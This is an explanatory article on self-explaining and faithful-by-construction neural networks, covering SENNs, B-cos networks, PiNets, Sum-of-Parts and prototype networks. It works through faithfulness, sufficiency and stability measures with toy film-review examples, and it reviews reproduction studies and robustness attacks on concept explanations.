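# Self-explaining and faithful-by-construction neural networks, and where their explanations fail

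## What it means to build the explanation into the model

A neural network is a program that learns from examples how to turn an input, such as a photograph or a piece of text, into an output, such as a label or a score. It does this through many layers of arithmetic with up to billions of numerical parameters, and nobody can tell why it gave a particular output by reading them. Self-explaining networks are designed to avoid this problem by first computing something a person can inspect, such as a few highlighted words or a short list of named features, and then computing the output from that. Researchers also call these networks "self-interpretable", "inherently interpretable" or "explainable by design", which *A Comprehensive Survey on Self-Interpretable Neural Networks* (Ji, Sun and colleagues, 2025) treats as synonyms.

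Suppose a program reads a film review and returns a score from −1 (most hostile) to 1 (most enthusiastic). It gives the review "The film was very good" a score of 1, and a user wants to know why.

### Explaining afterwards or on the way

A post hoc explanation comes from a separate method applied to an ordinary network after training. LIME, a popular method of this kind, feeds the network many copies of a review with various words blanked out, records the score the network gives each copy, and fits a weighted sum of the words to those scores (Camburu, 2020, *Explaining Deep Neural Networks*). The weights become the explanation, although the network never computed that sum. A built-in explanation, by contrast, is something the network computes and then uses to produce its score.

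The best-known argument for building the explanation into the model is *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, by the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018), which *Nature Machine Intelligence* published in 2019. Rudin was writing about decisions such as bail, parole and medical diagnosis. If a post hoc explanation agreed with the original model everywhere, the original would be redundant, so in practice the two must differ somewhere. If they agree on 90% of cases, the explanation is wrong for the other 10%, and a judge cannot tell whether the current case is one of them.

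Agreement on outputs would not settle the matter anyway, because two models can reach the same outputs from different features. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that the model depended on race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race too. But age and criminal history correlate with race, and COMPAS does not appear to be linear, so a linear model could depend on race even if COMPAS does not. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) make a related criticism of current tools for language models in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*. A probe, a small classifier fitted to a network's internal values, can show that those values contain some information without showing that the network uses it.

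Rudin's remedy was to use models that people can read in full, and perhaps to forbid black boxes in certain high-stakes settings wherever an equally accurate readable model exists. Rudin's main example is a list of three if-then rules about age, sex and prior offences. On data from Broward County, Florida, it predicted re-arrest about as accurately as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. Rudin called it a myth that interpretable models must be less accurate. This claim is most convincing for tables with meaningful columns, the source of most of Rudin's evidence. For language models, *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) reports that performance often falls as designers make the network sparser and easier to read.

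In the three-rule list, the explanation is also the entire model. This is hard to achieve with neural networks, because a network for photographs or reviews has to compute its explanation from raw pixels or words, and the part that does so is usually opaque.

### Faithful and plausible

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation describes the way the model reached its prediction, and plausibility is how convincing people find the explanation. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) urged researchers to distinguish the two, since an explanation can have either without the other.

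Suppose someone trains a text generator on explanations that people wrote and attaches it to the film-review program. For "The film was very good" it produces "The reviewer liked the film a great deal." This explanation is fluent and sensible, but nothing ties it to the computation behind the score. An explanation can also be faithful but implausible. Rudin describes a network for X-ray images that had learned to use the word "portable", which appeared in some images and indicated the type of X-ray machine. A faithful explanation would highlight that word, though no doctor would accept it as a sign of disease. It would still be more useful than a plausible but unfaithful explanation, because it would expose the fault.

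Jacovi and Goldberg suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome for a judge, because the judge would mistake it for the model's actual reasoning. The law sometimes requires faithfulness too. US lenders who refuse a loan must state their principal reasons, and Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, read the rules as requiring that those reasons reflect the real basis of the model's decision.

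Asking people whether an explanation looks right cannot establish that it is faithful, because they don't know how the model works. If they did, they would not need the explanation. It is also weak evidence of faithfulness if users make better decisions when they see the explanations. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the answers with nicer-looking highlights and would make fewer mistakes, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the model reached its answers.

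Rudin wrote that inherently interpretable models provide explanations faithful to what they compute. Zhong, Chen and Rudin (2025), in *Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent*, repeat the point for models made of logical rules, where it holds almost by definition. Jacovi and Goldberg answered that "inherently interpretable" is only a claim until someone has tested it, and that built-in explanations should undergo the same tests as post hoc ones.

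Jacovi and Goldberg use attention as a cautionary case. Attention weights are numbers, typically positive and summing to one, that set how much each word contributes to a later step of the network. Because these weights are part of the computation, several research groups treated them as explanations. Other researchers then trained networks that imitated the original network's predictions with different attention weights. Jacovi and Goldberg expected every explanation method to fail on some input, but instead of giving up on faithfulness, they called for measures of how faithful an explanation is for a given model, task and kind of input. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* similarly argues that readable designs make spurious steps easier to find, though they do not guarantee faithful reasoning.

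### The common form and what it leaves open

The main designs share a form that is easy to write down:

f(x) = g(e(x))

The extractor e turns the input x into an explanation e(x), and the predictor g turns the explanation into the prediction. Camburu gives a toy example for reviews. If the review contains "very good", e passes on the word "very" and g returns 1. Otherwise, if it contains "not good", e passes on "not" and g returns −0.8. Otherwise, if it contains "good", e passes on "good" and g returns 0.8. For any other review, e passes on nothing and g returns 0.

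In this form, g has access to the review only through e(x), so two reviews with the same explanation must get the same score. Many systems that display reasons lack this property. A language model that writes out its reasoning before answering computes the answer from the original question as well as from the reasoning, so *Hierarchical Concept Embedding & Pursuit for Interpretable Image Classification* (2026) argues that such reasoning is not guaranteed to be faithful. A network can also produce its explanation and its prediction on parallel branches. In *Aligned explanations in neural networks*, Lobet and Chiaromonte (2026) regard the result as still a rationalisation, only now produced inside the model. They require the model to compute the explanation first and then derive the prediction from it by a simple operation, ideally a weighted sum.

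A user of the toy program sees the review "The film was very good", the explanation "very" and the score 1. The word "very" is all that g received, but the user can't tell that e chose it because "good" came after it. In a real network, e is often much larger than g, and nothing in the form makes e readable. Ji and colleagues concede that the step from raw input to concepts may itself need post hoc analysis.

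The user also cannot tell how g uses the word "very". People put it before negative adjectives as readily as positive ones, but g treats it as a sign of the highest rating. Lobet and Chiaromonte raise this objection to networks that learn their own concepts, because the methods for labelling those concepts are subjective and inconsistent.

The word also carries more than a reader would find in it, and mutual information is the usual way to put a number on how much. It is the average amount by which learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another, in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. For an explanation E and a verdict Y,

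I(E; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | E)

where H(Y) is the uncertainty about the verdict beforehand and H(Y | E) is what remains, on average, after one has seen the explanation. Take a collection in which half the reviews are favourable, so that H(Y) is 1 bit. If e shows "very" for every favourable review and "not" for every unfavourable one, no uncertainty remains and the mutual information is 1 bit. If e shows "film" every time, it is 0. If e shows the matching word for nine reviews in ten of each kind and the wrong one for the tenth, it is about 0.53 bits.

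The calculation does not depend on what the words mean. If e showed "the" for favourable reviews and "a" for unfavourable ones, the result would again be 1 bit, though a reader would find no evidence in either word. By a standard theorem, the data processing inequality, g cannot extract more information about the verdict than e(x) contains. But e can still encode the whole verdict in a word that seems unrelated to it.

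Sufficiency and necessity approach the explanation differently, by changing the input. An explanation is sufficient if the prediction survives when everything else changes, and necessary if the prediction changes when the explanation does. One common way to measure this, which Shanklin and colleagues set out in formal terms, is to run the whole model on the selected words alone and then on the text with those words deleted. The rules of the toy program give these results:

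| Review | Word shown | Score | Score for that word alone | Score with that word deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The film was very good | very | 1 | 0 | 0.8 |
| The film was not good | not | −0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |
| The film was good | good | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |

Only "good" is both sufficient and necessary. "Not" is necessary, since deleting it reverses the score, but it is not sufficient. "Very" is not sufficient either, and deleting it changes the score by only 0.2, even though g computed the score from that word alone. The explanation is always sufficient for g, which receives nothing else, but it may not be sufficient for f, because running f again means running e again, this time on a text without "good".

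Part of an input can also be sufficient without being necessary. In "The film was good, really good", either "good" is sufficient by itself, so neither is necessary. Shanklin and colleagues prove that measures of sufficiency and necessity can rank two explanations for the same output in opposite orders, so anyone who reports that an explanation is faithful has to say which measure they used.

### Four designs and five families

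Four designs use the common form. A self-explaining neural network, here meaning a specific design from 2018, rates the review on a few concepts, multiplies each rating by a weight that depends on the review, and adds up the products. A prototype network compares the review with learned reference examples and computes the score from the similarities. A select-then-predict model passes only some of the review's words to the predictor. A concept bottleneck first predicts concepts that people have named, such as "praises the acting", and then computes the score from those predictions.

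Ji and colleagues sort the field into five families by the kind of explanation. Concept bottlenecks belong to the concept family and prototype networks to the prototype family. The function family consists of networks that people can write out as simple mathematical functions, and the rule family consists of networks that learn logical rules or decision trees. None of the four designs belongs to the function or rule family.

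Self-explaining neural networks and select-then-predict models both belong to the attribution family, where the explanation gives each feature's contribution. Selection counts as attribution because it gives each selected word a weight of one and every other word a weight of zero. Ji and colleagues warn that computing contributions in a separate structure does not make them meaningful, and that without further constraints they may reflect spurious correlations or become unstable.

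## Self-explaining neural networks: concepts weighted by input-dependent coefficients

In a linear regression, the weighted sum shown to the user is the one the model computes, so the explanation is faithful by construction. But the same weights apply to every input, which works badly for images and text. In *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018) kept the weighted sum but used a neural network to compute new weights for each input. They called this model a self-explaining neural network (SENN).

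### From linear regression to learned concepts

A linear regression on n features has the form

f(x) = θ₁x₁ + … + θₙxₙ + θ₀

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola give three reasons why a linear model is interpretable. Each feature xᵢ is something observable, each coefficient θᵢ gives the size and direction of that feature's effect, and the model adds the terms, so a reader can consider them one by one. They then generalise the model in stages and ask at each stage how to keep it interpretable in the same way.

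The first step is to let the coefficients depend on the input. Without the offset θ₀, the model becomes f(x) = θ(x)ᵀx, the sum of the products θᵢ(x)xᵢ. A neural network computes θ(x). In a film review, for example, the word "long" could have a negative coefficient if the film is a comedy and one near zero if it is a documentary.

On its own, this change ruins the explanation. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola concede that the model is now "surely no more interpretable than" any deep network, and the survey *Interpretability and Explainability* (2020) agrees. If a tiny edit to the review could produce completely different coefficients, the user can't learn from the current ones how the model treats similar reviews. So θ(x) has to vary slowly, and near any input x₀ the model should behave like a linear regression with coefficients θ(x₀).

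The next stage replaces raw features with concepts, because raw features such as single pixels mean little to people. A function h turns the input into k concept scores, and the model becomes f(x) = θ(x)ᵀh(x). The concepts can be sums over image regions, expert-designed filters, distances to reference examples, or features the network learns.

Finally, a more general aggregator g can take the place of addition:

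f(x) = g(θ₁(x)h₁(x), …, θₖ(x)hₖ(x))

This design has the common form f(x) = g(e(x)). The extractor e computes the pairs of concept scores and coefficients that the user sees, and the predictor g multiplies each pair and combines the products, which it did by addition in all the 2018 experiments. Researchers still use the design. *Self-Explaining Reinforcement Learning for Mobile Network Resource Allocation* (2025) applies it to dividing up a mobile network's capacity, with a separate row of coefficients for each possible output.

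Suppose a SENN for film reviews has three concepts, each scored from 0 to 1, and produces these values for one review:

| Concept | Score h | Coefficient θ | Contribution θh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Praises the acting | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.72 |
| Criticises the plot | 0.5 | −0.6 | −0.30 |
| Mentions a long running time | 0.8 | −0.1 | −0.08 |

The prediction is 0.72 − 0.30 − 0.08 = 0.34, which is mildly favourable. Another review, of a children's film, might get the same three concept scores but a coefficient of −0.5 for running time, so its prediction would be 0.72 − 0.30 − 0.40 = 0.02.

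### Five conditions

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola define a self-explaining model as one that has this form and meets five conditions. Here zᵢ stands for the product θᵢ(x)hᵢ(x).

- P1: g is monotone and completely additively separable. It can be written as g₁(z₁) + … + gₖ(zₖ), so one concept's contribution never alters the effect of another's.
- P2: ∂g/∂zᵢ ≥ 0 for every i. Raising a contribution never lowers the output.
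- P3: θ is locally difference-bounded by h. For every input x₀ there are numbers δ > 0 and L such that ‖x − x₀‖ < δ implies ‖θ(x) − θ(x₀)‖ ≤ L‖h(x) − h(x₀)‖. Near x₀, the coefficients can change at most L times as much as the concept scores do.
- P4: each hᵢ(x) is an interpretable representation of x.
- P5: k is small.

Addition satisfies P1 and P2, and the designer chooses k, so the difficult properties are P3 and P4. P3 is weaker than it looks because it lets L differ from input to input without an upper bound, so a network can satisfy it even if its coefficients vary widely. P3 also doesn't limit how fast the concept scores change, and later researchers found small changes to inputs that altered the concepts drastically but left the output the same.

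### How training pursues the conditions

To encourage P3, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola add a penalty to the quantity that training minimises. They derive it by imagining that the coefficients are constant. The output then depends on x only through the concept scores, and the chain rule gives

∇ₓf = ∇ₕf · J_h(x)

where ∇ₓf is the slope of the output with respect to the input, ∇ₕf is its slope with respect to the concept scores, and J_h(x) is the table of slopes of each concept score with respect to each input feature. In a model that is linear in its concepts, ∇ₕf is just the list of coefficients. A SENN should therefore have θ(x) ≈ ∇ₕf. This is hard to enforce directly, so they put θ(x) in place of ∇ₕf and penalise any mismatch between the two sides:

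‖∇ₓf(x) − θ(x)ᵀJ_h(x)‖

When g is addition, the product rule shows what the penalty measures. The full slope is

∇ₓf(x) = θ(x)ᵀJ_h(x) + h(x)ᵀJ_θ(x)

and the penalty is the size of the last term, which is the part of the slope that comes from changes in the coefficients. Take a single input with h(x) = x and θ(x) = x, so that f(x) = x². At x = 3 the explanation shows a coefficient of 3, but the output is actually rising at a rate of 6. The penalty is the missing 3. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) accordingly treats the penalty as a measure of how far a SENN is from a linear model.

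Learned concepts need something more. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola want them to preserve the relevant information in the input, to be few and non-overlapping for any one input, and to have a meaning that people grasp immediately. For the first aim they train h as part of an autoencoder, in which a second network, the decoder, tries to rebuild the input from the concept scores alone. The worse the reconstruction x̂, the higher the loss. For the second they encourage sparsity, which means pushing most of the concept scores towards zero on any one input. The whole objective is

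L_y(f(x), y) + λ‖∇ₓf(x) − θ(x)ᵀJ_h(x)‖ + ξL_h(x, x̂)

where L_y is the prediction error, L_h is the loss for learned concepts, and λ and ξ set how much the two additions count.

No term corresponds to the third aim. After training, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola show the user the few training examples that score highest on each concept, and the user has to work out what those examples have in common.

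### What the form guarantees

The form guarantees that the contributions add up to the output. Two extreme networks show how little else it guarantees.

In the constant-concept network, h(x) = 1 for every input and θ(x) = F(x), where F can be any black box. The output is F(x) × 1, so the network has the required form. For the first film review, the user would see one concept with a score of 1 and a coefficient of 0.34, which is just the prediction. P1, P2 and P5 hold, and P4 arguably does too, since a constant 1 is easy to understand. Only P3 rules out this network. Because h never changes, the right-hand side of P3 is always zero, which requires θ to be constant too.

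In training, however, P3 is only a penalty weighted by λ. For the constant-concept network, the penalty before weighting is the size of ∇F(x), so training can still produce this network if λ is small, and the penalty disappears if λ is zero. The reconstruction loss also penalizes this network, since no decoder can rebuild an image from the number 1, but that loss applies only when the network learns its concepts.

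The constant-coefficient network puts the black box in the concept instead, with h(x) = F(x) and θ = 1. The user sees a concept with a score of 0.34 and a coefficient of 1. P3 holds trivially with L = 0, and the penalty is zero. The explanation therefore depends entirely on P4, the condition that concepts be interpretable, which no loss term enforces. The reconstruction loss does not enforce it because the network can add concepts that store whatever the decoder needs and give them coefficients of zero. Sparsity limits how many concepts are active but does not affect what they mean.

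Ordinary neural networks are close to this second extreme, since their last layer typically takes a fixed weighted sum of learned features. Lobet and Chiaromonte therefore object that a SENN with learned concepts has two black boxes, one producing the concepts and one producing the coefficients, where an ordinary network has only the first. They argue that if the concepts were unambiguous, fixed coefficients would already make the model readable.

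A trained SENN usually lies between the two extremes. Raising λ makes the coefficients steadier, but it can also shift the network's complexity into the concepts, where no penalty applies. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola limited this by giving θ most of the capacity. In their network for colour photographs, θ had five convolutional layers and h had two. But even a small network can learn features that nobody recognises.

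### The 2018 results and attempts to reproduce them

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola tested SENNs on MNIST (images of handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes), the COMPAS data and several standard tabular datasets. On MNIST the network reached 99.11% accuracy with λ = 0 and 98.7% with λ = 1, the strongest penalty they used. On COMPAS it reached 82.02%, against 78.54% for logistic regression, a standard linear classifier. On CIFAR-10 it reached 78.56%, which they considered comparable to other models of that size.

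The COMPAS experiment did not test learned concepts, because for tabular data the model set h(x) = x and used the columns themselves as concepts. The data also excluded people whose label disagreed with that of at least 80% of otherwise identical people, so the 82.02% accuracy does not apply to the full dataset. The image experiments did test learned concepts. On MNIST, one concept seemed to correspond to diagonal strokes, which are common in sevens. On CIFAR-10, the concepts mostly picked out dominant colours and simple patterns such as stripes. When the network mistook a deer for a ship, the explanation suggested that the blue background had counted against "deer". A built-in explanation should expose this kind of fault, although the reading depends on someone's interpretation of the concept.

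They also tested faithfulness by removing a feature or concept (setting its coefficient to zero), recording how far the probability of the predicted class dropped, and checking whether the drops correlated with the coefficients. In the film-review example, removing praise for the acting lowers the score from 0.34 to −0.38. The drop must be exactly 0.72 because the aggregator is addition. The correlation can be imperfect only because the test compares θᵢ with a drop of θᵢhᵢ and because the network converts scores into probabilities. The test therefore checks the final addition, and both extreme networks would pass it, since removing their only concept removes the whole score.

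In *Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, a University of Amsterdam technical report, Elbaghdadi, Hussain and colleagues (2020) tried to reproduce the 2018 paper's work. Their accuracies were close to the originals, at 98.9% on MNIST and 80.9% on COMPAS. But they found that the model rarely generated good explanations, and that enforcing stability reduced accuracy more than the 2018 paper had reported. They proposed a different kind of autoencoder and reported that it made the explanations easier to interpret.

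In *Evaluating Explainable AI. A Comparative Study of SENN, IG, and LIME*, a 2024–2025 course project at the University of Trento, Gandini and Genoni also got 98.9% accuracy on MNIST and judged the SENN explanations not to be meaningful. They found LIME and another post hoc method more faithful and easier to interpret. Their comparison was mainly qualitative and used the Amsterdam code, so it is weak independent confirmation. Still, the two results fit the analysis of P4. A SENN can classify digits almost perfectly whether or not its concepts mean anything to people.

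*Self-Explaining Neural Networks Revisited*, a blog post about another attempt to improve the design, explains why an autoencoder is a poor way to obtain concepts. The autoencoder may store details irrelevant to the prediction, such as the slant of someone's handwriting, or spread one recognisable property over several scores. Small changes in the scores may also correspond to abrupt changes in the image. When the bloggers added noise to a SENN's concept scores and decoded them, the images were visibly worse than those from their own version.

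In *Q-SENN*, Norrenbrock, Rudolph and Rosenhahn (2023) criticised early SENNs for lacking accuracy and general applicability. Their version labels the relation between each class and each feature as positive, negative or neutral, and uses about five features per class. It kept most or all of the accuracy of an ordinary network on more complex datasets. Because the relations are fixed for each class, a user can read them once and apply them to every image, but this also makes the model close to the constant-coefficient network. Its value as an explanation therefore depends almost entirely on whether people can recognise the features.

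### Keeping the input as the features

Another response is to abandon learned concepts and set h(x) = x, so that the coefficients apply directly to pixels, but that alone achieves very little. Many ordinary networks use ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero, and Böhle, Fritz and Schiele (2022) note in *B-cos Networks* that a linear map accurately summarises such a network at every input. If the network has no offsets, then f(x) = ∇f(x)ᵀx, so it already has the form of a SENN with θ(x) = ∇f(x), and its stability penalty is zero at almost every input. Yet the coefficients are generally hard for people to interpret. The penalty also depends only on the slope at one point, and the region in which that slope holds may be tiny.

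Böhle and colleagues changed the arithmetic of the network so that the coefficients would resemble something. An ordinary unit with weights w computes

wᵀx = ‖w‖ ‖x‖ cos(x, w)

where cos(x, w) is the cosine of the angle between the input and the weights. It is 1 when they point in the same direction. A B-cos unit fixes the length of w at 1 and raises the size of the cosine to a power B while keeping its sign:

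B-cos(x; w) = ‖x‖ · |cos(x, w)|ᴮ · sgn(cos(x, w))

When the angle between the input x and the weights w is 60 degrees, the cosine is 0.5. If w has length 1, an ordinary unit then outputs 0.5‖x‖, but a B-cos unit with B = 2 outputs only 0.25‖x‖. The B-cos unit reaches its maximum only when its weights line up with the input. Training increases the output for the correct class, so the weights come to resemble patterns typical of that class. Each unit's output equals |cos(x, w)|ᴮ⁻¹ · wᵀx, a linear map scaled by a factor that depends on the input. Multiplying the maps of all the layers gives a single matrix W(x) with f(x) = W(x)x, and the row of W(x) for a class can be displayed as an image.

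Böhle and colleagues converted four standard image networks to B-cos networks and trained them on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. This changed accuracy only slightly, from a gain of 0.6 percentage points to a loss of 1.9. On CIFAR-10, raising B from 1.25 to 2.5 lowered accuracy from 93.8% to 92.4% but made the explanations better at locating objects. To measure this, the researchers built 500 grids of nine images from different classes and checked how much of the positive contribution to each class fell on the right image. B-cos explanations scored close to the maximum and beat every post hoc method they tried on the same networks. But the grids used only images that the networks had classified correctly with the most confidence, so the test leaves out hard cases, which are often the ones users most want explained. B-cos networks also took up to 60% longer to train and run.

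Lobet and Chiaromonte object that a B-cos network does not compute W(x) before its prediction. The matrix appears only when someone multiplies the layers together. This objection is weaker than the one against LIME, because the B-cos sum is exact, while LIME fits a sum that the model never matched exactly. Still, a B-cos explanation is a rewriting of the computation, whereas a SENN computes its coefficients before it makes the prediction.

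Their own design, Pointwise-interpretable Networks or PiNets, computes the coefficients first. An encoder extracts information from the input x, and a decoder turns it into coefficients π(x). The network multiplies these by features z that the designer has chosen, such as the original pixels, and adds up the products:

y = a + Σ πᵢ(x)zᵢ

Lobet and Chiaromonte judge explanations by four criteria, which they illustrate with a photograph of a cat beside a litter box. An explanation is meaningful if it highlights the cat and ignores the box. It is robust if it does not depend on context, so that removing the box would not change how the cat is highlighted. It is sufficient if the model reaches the same prediction from the highlighted part alone. It is aligned if the model computes its prediction directly from the explanation, and this is the only criterion that the form of a self-explaining network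 guarantees.

Their main experiment used synthetic images with a shape in some or all of the four quarters, and the network had to decide whether any shape was a triangle. They scored each explanation by multiplying the share of triangle pixels it highlighted by the share of other pixels it left out. PiNets with a very simple decoder classified the images accurately, but their explanations scored close to chance and looked random. Lobet and Chiaromonte attribute this to the encoder computing the answer and the decoder only passing it along in the coefficients. The constant-concept network works in much the same way, but here the behavior arose through ordinary training.

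A decoder that preserved the spatial layout of the image produced far better explanations. Before any tuning, these PiNets beat Grad-CAM, a popular post hoc method for images. But when Lobet and Chiaromonte used the true triangle positions to choose the best brightness cut-off for each method, the basic PiNet needed help to match Grad-CAM. Penalising the network if its explanation changed when it ran again on the highlighted pixels helped, as did averaging ten PiNets, which still gives a single weighted sum. Averaging also gave the smallest drop in accuracy when the models saw only their own highlighted pixels. Showing the network 25 true triangle maps during training made the explanations nearly perfect, but such maps are rarely available for real tasks.

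In a second experiment, a PiNet learned to predict how many pixels of a satellite image were under water, without labels showing which pixels those were. Its map of the water overlapped with the hand-drawn one by 0.256, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match, compared with 0.332 for a similar network trained on pixel labels. For dry land, the two networks scored about the same, at 0.819 and 0.814.

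This PiNet replaced all the features z with ones, so its prediction was the sum of its coefficients. In SENN terms the concepts were constant, which violates P3. The explanation was still informative, because the decoder had to assign each pixel to a class and the total had to match the flooded area. Constraints on the architecture and a precise training target can therefore partly substitute for Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola's stability penalty.

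### Scoring features one at a time

Even with readable features and sensible coefficients, a list of separate contributions may fail to describe what the model does. Suppose a model outputs 1 if a review contains both "not" and "good", and 0 otherwise. For a review with both words, the explanation gives "not" a contribution a and "good" a contribution b. If only "not" is present, the model outputs 0, so the explanation is off by |a|. If only "good" is present, it is off by |b|. If both are present, it is off by |1 − a − b|. These errors add up to at least 1 for any a and b. A single contribution of 1 for the pair, counted only when both words are present, reduces the total error to zero.

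In *Sum-of-Parts*, You, Qu and colleagues (2023) prove a general version. They define the insertion error for a set S of features as the gap between the true effect of adding S to an empty input and the sum of the contributions that lie within S. For functions that add two overlapping products of features, they prove a lower bound on the total error, over all possible sets, of any explanation that scores features individually. The bound grew exponentially with the number of features when they computed it. If an explanation scores groups of features instead, at most m well-chosen groups bring the error to zero for a polynomial with m terms.

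The theorem in You et al. limits how well one fixed list of contributions can predict the effect of adding features. It also limits the accuracy of models that compute each term from one feature alone. It does not support their broader conclusion that models which score single features cannot perform well when features are highly correlated. If the coefficients can depend on the whole input, as in a SENN, the model can match any function exactly, because the constant-concept network can.

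The exponential growth in total error is also less alarming than it sounds, because the number of sets grows exponentially too. With 30 features and every contribution set to zero, the total error in their example is about 2,000 over roughly a billion sets. The average error per set is tiny, even though that explanation would be useless for the full input.

For an image, their own model, Sum-of-Parts, picks up to 20 groups of patches, each covering a fifth of the image. An existing network, left unchanged, makes a prediction from each group alone. Another component weights these predictions, giving many of them zero, and the output is their weighted sum. On a version of ImageNet, the error rate was 26.7%, compared with 50.1% for the best earlier model that builds its predictions from parts of the image. The unchanged network had an error rate of 9.7% on whole images, so Sum-of-Parts was still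 considerably less accurate. The user learns which patches counted and by how much, but not how the network used the patches within a group.

You et al. worked with cosmologists to apply the model to simulated maps of matter in the universe. In predictions of the average density of matter, large empty regions received 50.7% of the weight on average, and dense clusters 34.0%. They also tested whether the component that chooses the groups might already be predicting the class and encoding it in the choice of patches. They trained a separate network to predict an image's class from the outlines of the groups alone. Its accuracy was 0.1%, no better than chance, compared with 13.4% for groups derived from one post hoc method.

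## Explanations that change when the prediction does not

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola wanted similar inputs to receive similar explanations. They made this property, called stability, a main aim of the SENN and proposed a way to measure it.

### The local stability estimate

The local stability estimate is the value of L that an input actually needs under P3, the condition that the coefficients θ change at most L times as much as the concept scores h:

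L̂(x) = max ‖θ(x′) − θ(x)‖ / ‖h(x′) − h(x)‖

The maximum is over all inputs x′ within a small distance ε of x, and a low value means that the coefficients are stable. Take the first film review from the SENN example and a copy with one word changed:

| Concept | Score, original | Score, copy | Coefficient, original | Coefficient, copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Praises the acting | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
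| Criticises the plot | 0.5 | 0.6 | −0.6 | −0.3 |
| Mentions a long running time | 0.8 | 0.8 | −0.1 | 0.2 |

Both predictions are 0.34, but in the copy the acting counts half as much and a long running time counts in the film's favour. The coefficients changed by √(0.4² + 0.3² + 0.3²) ≈ 0.58 and the concept scores by 0.1, so the ratio is 5.8. The estimate for this review is at least 5.8, since another copy might give a higher ratio.

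Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola used this measure to compare the SENN with LIME, SHAP (a post hoc method that divides the credit for a prediction among the features), and several methods based on the slope of the output. The SENN was consistently and substantially more stable. In a simpler demonstration, they added faint random noise to an image of a digit. The predicted probability changed by at most 0.0001, but the post hoc explanations changed visibly.

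The comparison was not quite even. Only the SENN was trained with a penalty for unstable coefficients. The post hoc methods have no concepts, so for them the researchers divided by the change in the input rather than the change in the concepts. This makes no difference for tabular data, where the SENN used the columns as its concepts, but with learned concepts the two ratios are in different units. The researchers could also search for the SENN's worst case efficiently by using its gradients, but they gave LIME only 40 trials per input and the other methods 200. A weak search tends to miss the worst case, so LIME may be even less stable than it appeared.

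The weight λ on the stability penalty controls a trade-off between stability and accuracy. On COMPAS and a breast cancer dataset, more stability generally meant less accuracy, although the penalty often improved accuracy, probably by reducing overfitting. In one COMPAS example, two people differed only in whether they were recorded as African American, and their explanations were more similar when the network had been trained with the penalty.

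### Stable coefficients, unstable concepts

A SENN's explanation includes both concept scores and coefficients, but the numerator of the ratio includes only the coefficients. Zheng, Fernandes and Prakash (2019) tested the concept scores in *Analyzing the Interpretability Robustness of Self-Explaining Models*.

Researchers trained a SENN with 12 concepts on MNIST, using the original SENN code. They then took an image of a 9 and searched for changes that would bring its concept scores close to those of a particular 2 without changing the predicted label. No pixel could change by more than 0.3, a common limit in such tests, on a scale that usually runs from 0 for black to 1 for white. The search produced an image that still looked much like the original 9 and kept its predicted label, but had concept scores resembling those of the 2.

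To see how general this was, they measured distances between concept scores across the test set. A natural image is normally much closer to the nearest image of its own digit than to the nearest image of any other digit. After alteration, an image was typically closer to an image of a different digit than a natural image is to its nearest neighbour of the same digit. The result is strong because there were only 100 randomly chosen targets for the altered images, while a natural image's nearest neighbour could be anywhere in the test set.

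The coefficients barely changed. Zheng and colleagues had expected them to respond as if the input were a 2, and could not explain why they did not. If the altered 9 and the real 2 have similar concept scores but different labels, the difference in labels probably comes mostly from the coefficients, as it would in the constant-concept network.

The local stability estimate misses this failure because it divides by the change in h, so unstable concepts make the estimate look better. Suppose another copy of the film review lowers the score for praising the acting from 0.9 to 0.5, for criticising the plot from 0.5 to 0, and for running time from 0.8 to 0.6, while the coefficients stay the same. The prediction is still 0.40 − 0 − 0.06 = 0.34. One of the three reasons has disappeared, but the ratio is 0 / 0.67 = 0, which counts as perfect stability. Even if the coefficients had also changed by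 0.58, as in the first copy, the ratio would have been 0.87 instead of 5.8.

PrototypeDL, an early prototype network, uses the distances between the input and 15 learned reference images as its concept scores. Its coefficients are the same for every input, so its local stability estimate is always zero. Zheng and colleagues still changed its explanation without changing its label by altering the input. One image of a 2 was originally 0.23 from the nearest prototype of a 2. After alteration it was 1.12 from the nearest 2 and 0.94 from a 0, but the network still labelled it a 2. This is possible because the label depends on a weighted sum of all 15 distances. A user who looks at the closest prototype would conclude that the network called the image a 2 because it looked like a 0.

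### Later prototype networks and concept bottlenecks

Later prototype networks compare patches of a photograph with learned prototypes of object parts. Huang, Xue and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation and Improvement of Interpretability for Self-Explainable Part-Prototype Networks*, measured how stable these matches are on the CUB bird photographs, which have labels for 15 body parts. They drew a box around the patch that best matched each prototype, listed the body parts inside it, added random noise to the photograph and made the list again. The stability score is the percentage of cases in which the two lists are identical. ProtoPNet, the first network of this type, scored between 54% and 60%, depending on the underlying image network. ProtoTree, which arranges its prototypes in a decision tree, scored between 20% and 29%.

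This test is strict, since a small shift that pushes the bird's breast out of the box counts as a failure. It also doesn't check whether the predicted species stayed the same, so some explanations may have changed along with the prediction. The ranking also depends on the kind of change. *The Co-12 Recipe for Evaluating Interpretable Part-Prototype Image Classifiers* (Nauta and Seifert, 2023) describes an experiment with cropped and rotated images in which ProtoPNet found different prototypes, some from other classes, while ProtoTree's decision path did not change. Scores have risen since, but *OPAL* (2026) reports only 75.9 out of 100 for its own network, the second-best score in its comparison.

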